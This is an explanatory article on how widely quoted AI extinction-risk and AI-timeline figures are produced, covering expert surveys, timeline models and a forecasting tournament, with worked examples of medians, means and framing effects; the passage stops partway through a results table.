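# Where Widely Cited AI Risk and Timeline Numbers Come From

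## What goes into a forecast number

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take one of two forms. A timeline gives the date by which AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the work of a software engineer. A risk estimate gives the probability that AI will cause some disaster, up to human extinction. Some forecasters survey researchers, while others hold forecasting tournaments, extend the line on a graph, write computer simulations, or state a personal view. Journalists and officials who quote the resulting number seldom say how it was produced. A number's provenance is its full path from the first inputs, through any calculation, to the sentence that quotes it.

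Two well-known figures look alike but were produced in different ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That figure is the median of the probabilities given by 1,321 researchers. The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, dated the full automation of coding to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo got that date by entering his own estimates into a simulation he helped build. His colleague Eli Lifland entered different estimates into the same model and got mid-2030.

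### The four ingredients

A forecast combines up to four things: measurements, the extrapolation of a trend, judgment inputs, and the structure of a model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a very simple timeline that uses all four. It extends the revenue of AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. The measurement is the leading companies' revenue, which was about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Revenue was growing about 4.1-fold a year, and the extrapolation continues that rate. The endpoint of $100 trillion a year is a judgment input, meaning a quantity that somebody chose or estimated rather than measured. The structure is the decision to use revenue as a proxy for AI ability and to assume that it grows at a constant rate. The calculation gives the end of 2031. This date is a modeled output, meaning a result that follows from the chosen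 inputs and structure. The forecasters give it only some weight because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

The ingredients overlap more than the example suggests. An extrapolation starts from data, but somebody has to pick the shape of the curve. In December 2025 Kokotajlo expected each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate) to come faster than the one before. When he switched to a curve with steady doublings and left his other inputs alone, the date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. The choice of model structure can matter even more. The 2025 journal version of the survey paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues lists the median dates that published models give for human-level or transformative AI. These run from 2052, for a model based on the computing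 power of the human brain, to after the year 3000, for one that counts the scientific insights still missing. Most of the listed forecasts based on opinion without an explicit model are much closer together, between 2031 and 2060, though the forecasters may have been reading one another's work. The exceptions are the survey's own dates for when machines could take over every occupation, which were 2164 in the 2022 round and 2116 in the 2023 round.

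A survey figure has fewer visible parts. Grace and colleagues measured what researchers answered, but not the evidence or reasoning behind each answer.

### A date from three inputs

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a small model that a reader can work through by hand. It tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, an uplift of 20 at the point where AI can replace human coders, and a doubling of uplift minus 1 every 5 months. The waiting time is the gap divided by the growth rate:

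- Gap: (20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19-fold, or about 4.25 doublings.
- Growth rate: one doubling per 5 months, or 0.2 doublings a month.
- Wait: 4.25 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. Staff surveys at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, showed reported uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 2 months. Kokotajlo's group corrected for one unusually strong model and got 3.5 months. He then settled on 5, partly out of deference to colleagues who felt that progress was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same calculation gives a wait of 15 months, and AI takes over coding in November 2027. With 10 months, the wait is 42 months and the date is early 2030. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, which Kokotajlo adjusted by feel. The survey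 data are also weak, because they record what employees believed about their own speed, and the earlier figure is a median among heavy users while the later one is a geometric mean.

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how far the result moves. It also shows which disputes hardly affect the forecast. Raising the finishing line from 20 to 32, the value the group's full simulation implies, adds less than four months, because an extra 60 percent is well under one doubling. The forecast depends far more on today's uplift, and if AI now speeds engineers up by only 4 percent, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the wait grows to 44 months.

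Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, presents a model with 8 inputs as an alternative to the AI Futures Project's simulation, which then had 33. Kwa found that the two inputs that delayed the date most were how quickly further software improvements get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more of the work. Kwa also reported that one input to the larger simulation, which controls whether time horizons grow at an accelerating rate, could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The August 2026 version of that simulation relies mainly on coding uplift, in part because people disagreed so strongly about that input.

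### Terms for uncertainty

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish three kinds of probability in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Inductive probabilities come from past cases, as when an insurer counts the accidents of similar drivers. Deductive probabilities come from a trusted theory of how the thing works. A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, justified by that person's judgment. Almost all probabilities of AI catastrophe are subjective, because no such catastrophe has happened before and no accepted theory describes one.

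A forecast of a date is usually a probability distribution, which spreads belief over many possible years. In December 2025, Lifland gave automated coding a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032 and a 90 percent chance by 2085. People generally quote only the median, which here is mid-2032.

An aggregate combines many people's answers into one figure, and there are several ways to calculate it. Suppose five people give 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 percent, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 16 percent. In the real survey, the median answer on extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right should prefer the mean, while someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless should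 prefer the median. For dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 percent in 2047, so that widely quoted date need not be any particular researcher's view.

Elicitation is the procedure for asking people to state a probability or a date, and it can change their answers. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. The date by which machines had a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task was 34 years away in the first group's forecasts and 17 years away in the second's. A change caused by a question's wording or answer format, rather than its content, is called a framing effect.

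Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10 percent will occur. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which cannot exist for human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary events helps little, because a forecaster could overstate very rare dangers by orders of magnitude without visibly hurting her score.

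### Different events under similar names

Dates for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work) and similar terms often appear side by side, even though the definitions behind them differ. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, sets out forecasts from five groups, each with its own definition. Even the same abbreviation can stand for different things. "HLMI" means high-level machine intelligence in the researcher survey, but in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* it means human-level machine intelligence, which has a lower threshold.

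| Name | What has to happen | Median date | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | AI researchers in 2023 (Grace and colleagues) |
| Human-level machine intelligence | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 | Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey (AI Futures Project) |
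| AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website | AI meets four conditions, which include robotic skills | 2033 | Metaculus users in February 2026 (80,000 Hours) |
| Transformative AI | AI has at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution | 2052 | Ajeya Cotra's 2020 calculation from computing power (Grace and colleagues) |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 | Daniel Kokotajlo in 2026 (AI Futures Project) |

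Machines that beat human workers at every task (high-level machine intelligence) also beat them at every cognitive task (human-level machine intelligence), so a consistent forecaster can't date the first event before the second. Part of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047 therefore comes from the different definitions. The rest comes from different respondents and two more years of AI progress, and the two dates alone don't show how much each contributes.

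Risk figures have the same problem. "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, so its probability must be at least as high as that of extinction alone. The question behind the 5 percent also has no deadline. Extinction by 2100 is a narrower outcome with a time limit, so the same person should give it a lower probability.

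Dates can also be conditional. The researchers who gave 2047 had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has given dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Before then, the project's supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of its members were already assuming there would be none, so it is unclear whether the mid-2028 date allows for them.

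### Judgment as an input and judgment as a result

Kwa describes the assumptions behind the METR model as "basically educated guesses". The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its inputs and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Its website lets visitors change these guesses and see how the date changes. Forecasters can also apply judgment after the calculation. In December 2025 the simulation gave late 2030 with Lifland's inputs, but he published mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. A date adjusted in this way is an all-things-considered forecast rather than the model's output.

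Judgment is harder to evaluate when it is presented as a result. A bare "10 percent chance of extinction" looks like a finding but gives the reader no inputs to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and argue that governments should not base costly policies on them, because officials owe the public an explanation that such numbers cannot provide. Even a careful model can end up presenting judgment as a result. Kwa's note has the date 2032 in its title, but the caveat that Kwa does not put much weight on the exact timeline appears far down the page.

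None of this makes the use of judgment a fault. Insurers also have to decide which drivers count as similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the choice of comparison cases always comes down to the analyst's intuition. With AI the judged share is larger and outcomes offer less correction. That is a reason to find out where the judgment sits and how much depends on it, and five questions do most of the work:

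- Which event is it? The answer includes any deadline and any condition, such as uninterrupted progress.
- Who answered, or who built the model? When the organisers of an event at Harvard put nearly the same extinction question to their audience, the mean was 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to a self-selected audience, changes in the question and its answer format, and the two years between the surveys.
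- What did somebody measure? For the 5 percent, only opinions. For mid-2028, among other things, the performance of AI systems on coding tasks.
- What did somebody choose? Choices include the inputs, the shape of a curve, the wording of a question and the kind of average.
- Which input dominates? In the survey, taking the mean in place of the median more than triples the figure. In the three-input model, the date depends mostly on the doubling time and on how much AI helps engineers today.

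## Survey medians and the 5 percent extinction figure

The 5 percent chance of human extinction or disempowerment is the median answer researchers gave to a survey question, not a calculation based on the possible causes of a disaster. The researchers did not agree on 5 percent. The middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points, and Grace and colleagues found that one researcher in ten gave at least 25 percent on a closely related question.

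### The surveys

The 5 percent figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 and 2022 it contacted people who had recently published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It had working email addresses for 18,459 authors that year, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) answered. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, so most results come from only part of the sample. The 2023 results appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

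Grace and colleagues give these results for the three waves, with the number of answers behind each date:

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259 answers) | 2138 (97 answers) | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 (461 answers) | 2164 (202 answers) | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 (1,714 answers) | 2116 (774 answers) | 5% |

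The tasks date hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, during which ChatGPT launched. The occupations date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower skills have also shifted. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15.

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, but its results were "coming soon" according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the method. The figures in circulation therefore reflect what researchers thought in October 2023, and opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35 percent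 of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress, but they were choosing the pace that would make them most optimistic, and stopping was not an option, so the two percentages can't show how far opinion has moved.

### Four questions about catastrophe

In 2023 AI Impacts put three versions of the extinction question to separate random groups. The basic version was "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." The deadline version added "within the next 100 years" at the end. The loss-of-control version replaced "future AI advances" in the basic version with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

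Every respondent was also asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat human workers at every task). They were told to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
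| Basic version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Deadline version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Loss-of-control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Five outcomes ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The often-quoted range of 38 to 51 percent is the last column of this table. The range reflects differences between the questions, not a margin of error around one result. A claim that "half of AI researchers" see a 10 percent risk uses the top of the range. The figures count everyone who answered 10 percent or more. One passage in the published paper describes them as counting answers above 10 percent, but that can't be right for the loss-of-control version, because if 51 percent had answered above 10, the median would be above 10 too.

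Respondents gave a higher mean probability to extinction from losing control of AI (19.4 percent) than to extinction from AI advances in general (16.2 percent), even though the first is only one way the second could happen. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance would seldom produce, and the much smaller 2022 groups differed in the same direction (20.5 against 15.7 percent). Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine, which is a framing effect.

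The deadline made little difference to the mean estimate, which was 14.4 percent within a century and 16.2 percent with no time limit. Taken literally, these figures would put almost nine-tenths of the risk in the next hundred years. Some respondents may believe that, and others may have paid little attention to the deadline.

The five-outcome question had the lowest mean of the four questions, though it should have had the highest. It assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and its worst category covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example. The mean for that category was probably low because respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

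### Round numbers and a long tail

People who estimate a small probability tend to answer with round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 20. A small invented survey shows what this does to the result. Suppose twenty people answer, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80

The tenth and eleventh answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 323, so the mean is about 16 percent. Nine of the twenty people, or 45 percent, gave at least 10 percent. These results are close to those for the basic version of the real question.

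The four highest answers make up 71 percent of the total. If the person who said 80 had said 8, the mean would fall to 12.6 percent and the median would stay at 5. The median depends on the answers near the middle, and it can jump when a few of them change. If two of the three people who said 5 had said 10, the median would double to 10 percent while the mean rose by only half a point.

The real survey contains such a jump. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the basic version and 51 percent for the loss-of-control version. Because the second share is above one half, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent. A reader who saw only the medians would think one group was twice as worried as the other.

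A median can also stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 percent, but the median was 5 percent both times. The median's stability since 2016 is therefore weak evidence that researchers' views have been stable.

The medians for the five outcomes don't form a possible forecast because they add up to 75 percent, while each respondent's answers had to add up to 100. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists them, from best outcome to worst, as 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. The means, at 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9 percent, do add up to 100. Each median fairly describes the answers to one item, but the five together need not match any respondent's views.

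*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, discusses another way to combine probabilities, the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root. It gives very small answers much more influence than the ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of 1 and 10 percent is 5.5 percent, and replacing the 1 with 0.1 lowers it only to 5.05 percent. The geometric method gives 3.2 percent for the first pair and 1.0 percent for the second. Someone who trusts the very low answers has a reason to prefer this method. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the whole result zero, as the two zeros in the invented survey above would.

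### How AI Impacts arrived at 2047

AI Impacts built the 2047 date from respondents' answers in four steps.

1. Each respondent gave three points: either the number of years until the chance would be 10, 50 and 90 percent, or the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years.
2. The team cleaned the answers. It removed sets in which the probability fell as time went on, since the chance that something has happened by a given year can't shrink. It turned "never" into 100 million years.
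3. The team fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100 percent, and two adjustable numbers set its shape.
4. The team averaged all the curves, year by year. The average reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047.

The averaging uses probabilities because a few enormous answers would have determined an average of the years. Among people who named the year for a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years away, while the mean in Adamczewski's table of the raw answers is 1,310 years.

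Averaging probabilities brings in an effect of its own. Take three invented respondents, one who expects such machines soon, one in the middle and one who doubts that they will come this century:

| Years from now | Early | Middle | Doubtful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% | 2% | 41% |
| 30 | 97% | 50% | 5% | 51% |
| 50 | 100% | 80% | 12% | 64% |
| 100 | 100% | 98% | 30% | 76% |

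The average passes 50 percent after about 29 years, but would do so after 16 years without the doubtful respondent. It is less certain than either of the two confident respondents. It gives a 23 percent chance within ten years, mostly because of one respondent, and still hasn't reached 80 percent after a century, because of another. The median probability in each year would match that of the middle respondent, who reaches 80 percent after 50 years.

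Adamczewski found that in the real data, too, the median of the curves starts lower than the mean and later overtakes it, so the median gives a narrower spread of dates. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched all three points exactly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and can't, in general, pass through three points, and Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15 percent of respondents. One person had put the chance at 90 percent by a date 150 years away, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent.

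### Tasks, occupations and answer formats

The 2116 date is for machines that can do every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 should expect them to do so at every occupation by about the same time. However, the two dates are 69 years apart. AI Impacts has found a gap of more than sixty years in all three waves of the survey, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know the cause.

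The questions differed in more than one word. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue uninterrupted. People who got the occupations question first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and then gave a date for all occupations. Having just thought about the hardest case may have led them to give a later date. Based on trial interviews, Grace and colleagues also suspected that some people took "occupations" to include physical work that "tasks" did not, or estimated when companies would adopt the machines, although the question asked only about feasibility.

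AI Impacts also tried a third approach. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then assumed progress would continue at the same pace. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. This slightly supports the tasks date, but the answers are still the researchers' own judgments, and nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

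The two answer formats also gave different dates, 17 and 34 years away. The raw answers already contain a gap, so the fitted curves did not create it. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median of 20 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 50 percent. AI Impacts can't tell which format is more accurate and weights them equally, so the 2047 date is a compromise between 2040 and 2057.

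The table shows how far each choice shifts the year in which the chance reaches 50 percent. The 2023 answers are the same throughout.

| What goes into the result | Year |
|---|---|
| Tasks question, only people who filled in years | 2040 |
| Tasks question, both formats (the published figure) | 2047 |
| Tasks question, only people who filled in probabilities | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations merged with equal weight, median of the curves (Adamczewski) | 2073 |
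| Occupations question, both formats (the published figure) | 2116 |

Adamczewski argues for merging the questions because readers will remember only one date and, given two results, can pick the one that suits them. The merged forecast gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. These figures don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. An argument against merging is that if respondents understood the two questions as different events, the merged date describes neither.

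Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the preprint and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the earlier date, 2047 for tasks, and one also gave 2116 for occupations. The evidence for 2047 is no better than the evidence for 2116, and readers who see only 2047 miss the best available sign of how uncertain both dates are, which is the gap between them.

### The people who did not answer

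Critics of the 5 percent figure have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to reply to the survey, which had a 15 percent response rate. On the five-outcome question, 58 percent of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for the whole group would be below 5 percent. A gap of nine percentage points between respondents and non-respondents would not be unusual.

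AI Impacts tried to prevent such a difference. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents got $50 or an equivalent reward for a survey that took about 16 minutes. In an earlier test on a small group, the payment had substantially raised the response rate. The team also sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders. The emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so recipients could have worked out more about the topic.

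The team then checked who had taken part by looking up public information on random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among those who answered as among those who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as invited researchers overall, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. The shortfall in Asia would, if anything, make the median extinction estimate too low, because researchers who took their first degree there gave a median of 10 percent, against 5 percent for those from North America and Europe.

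Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on answers, and researchers with 1,000 or more citations were about as worried as everyone else. But among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field, only 48 percent gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 5 percent or more, so the median in that group was below 5 percent.

AI Impacts' best reply to concerns about selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median on the extinction questions was 5 percent, the same as the whole sample's. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise an alarm, so campaigners probably did not produce the result. Respondents who had thought a lot about these impacts gave a median of 9 percent, which could mean that thinking about the risk makes people more worried or that worried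 people think about it more. The reply is weaker against the possibility that researchers who find the topic silly ignored the invitation, though many of them would not have known the topic because the invitation was vague.

People who quit the survey partway could not have changed the median much. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96 percent answered each question they saw. AI Impacts calculated the worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is also 5 percent.

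### Leading questions and forecasting skill

A second complaint is about the survey's subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey to effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the threats to humanity's existence. Critics of that focus object that speculative future scenarios draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and lost privacy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the movement, was one of the survey's two funders. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please anyone because money for this kind of work was easy to find, and that it spent much of what it raised on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. The critics may be right about priorities, but that is no reason to think the median would be different under another funder.

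The questions could still be leading. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while they took the survey, and it compared several wordings, which produced answers within a factor of about two of each other. But all four questions mention extinction and ask for a number, so the comparison couldn't test how those features affected the answers. A respondent who had never considered extinction had to consider it, and answering 0 percent may have felt overconfident.

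The answer scale may matter more. In a separate study, college graduates gave far lower extinction probabilities after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. AI Impacts responds that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would round to 0 or 1, not 5. This addresses rounding, but not people who have no settled number in mind and build one from whatever the question offers. AI Impacts adds that researchers who have thought more about the subject, and so have probably encountered other rare dangers to compare it with, give similar or higher figures.

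The organisers largely concede the objection that their respondents may not be skilled forecasters. The respondents are experts in AI, and research on expert prediction gives little reason to expect specialists to forecast well. They also disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Averaging the answers cancels out individual errors only when those errors point in different directions. When one answer format puts the date twice as far away as another, a whole group has shifted together, and a larger sample would reproduce the shift more precisely. AI Impacts says that the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates". It argues that they are worth collecting because policymakers have to bet on some view of the future anyway, and because the answers show that some people who work in AI are worried.

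### The UCL survey

A University College London (UCL) survey, published in 2025 by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, seems at first to contradict all this. Its sample was about 50 percent larger than AI Impacts' 2023 sample. About 3 percent of respondents raised existential worries in response to an open question, which let them write whatever came to mind.

AI Impacts considers the UCL method weaker because the response rate was 4 percent, the choice of whom to invite was not transparent, and the researchers apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys. AI Impacts is defending its own work, and a low response rate is a problem for both surveys. Yet the two results could differ this much even if the same people had answered both, because the UCL survey's open question measured which concerns came to mind first, while AI Impacts asked for the probability of an event it named. A researcher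 who thinks false information is almost certain to spread and extinction has a 5 percent chance could consistently write about false information in the UCL survey and answer 5 percent in the AI Impacts survey.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by how many people called them an extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. In the same survey, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The survey did not ask whether researchers dismiss extinction or consider it their main fear, so the 3 percent and 5 percent figures do not show either.

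## Forecasting tournaments and very small probabilities

AI Impacts paid its respondents for answering, whether or not their answers turn out to be right. In a forecasting tournament, people compete to give accurate probabilities for specific events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 90 percent to an event that happened gets a penalty of 0.01, and someone who gave 50 percent gets 0.25. To be scored, each question needs a resolution criterion, a rule that decides whether the event has happened. Many tournaments put people in teams, where they can read one another's arguments and revise their answers.

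Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, report that some people consistently forecast more accurately than others. The best of them, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators call superforecasters, earned the title over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the programme aimed to help intelligence analysts, which required questions that resolve quickly, and that assessing extreme events "never was the goal". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to threats to humanity's survival, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find.

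### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. The tournament had 172 questions. Everyone forecast the chance of extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and a random selection of shorter-run questions, such as how much money would go into the largest AI training run. The work had four stages:

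1. Each person gave forecasts privately.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The institute merged the teams, so that both groups argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning. Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward participants for accuracy, so the institute instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. This rewards understanding one's opponents, but a person can predict everyone else's answers perfectly even if the whole group is wrong.

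In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director about the final medians. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the extinction questions, "extinction" also included a fall in population to about 5,000. In forecasts for a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that field.

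| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% | 6 |

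The two groups agreed about asteroids and similar dangers, where forecasters can count past impacts. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts don't inflate every small probability. The groups differed widely on risks with no past cases, where forecasters had to rely on judgment.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economics paper that reuses the tournament's results, gives a range of 0.55 to 1.23 percent around the superforecasters' median of 1 percent and 3.41 to 10 percent around the experts' median of 6 percent. These ranges show how much each median might vary with a different sample of similar people. They don't include each person's own uncertainty or any effect of the questions' wording.

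The experts were volunteers, and the institute does not claim that they represent their fields. About 42 percent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One reader of the results pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the experts' 3 percent estimate partly reflects which experts stayed in the tournament.

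### Four months of argument

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups' forecasts closer together. On extinction caused by AI by 2100, the superforecasters' median moved from 0.5 to 0.38 percent and the AI experts' from 6 to 3 percent. The experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight on this change, because participants influenced one another and the news may have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) concludes that few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

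The tournament's format may have contributed, since people worked on an online platform, often with a dozen anonymous teammates, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Some exchanges also stalled because people disagreed about what counts as evidence. Karger describes experts citing a published risk estimate and superforecasters replying that it was one philosopher's opinion.

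A later project by the institute makes lack of effort a less likely explanation. It brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25 percent and others at 0.1 percent. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and their estimates hardly converged. The organisers then looked for short-run questions whose answers would change people's minds. The answer to the best one would be expected to close about one point of the 25-point gap by 2030.

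The two sides disagreed less on other questions than on their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to a broader set of AI disasters, which included the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. A person's figure for 2100 depends on how soon they think things could go wrong as well as whether they think they will.

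In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation of the deadlock. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is influences all three.

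### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
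|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
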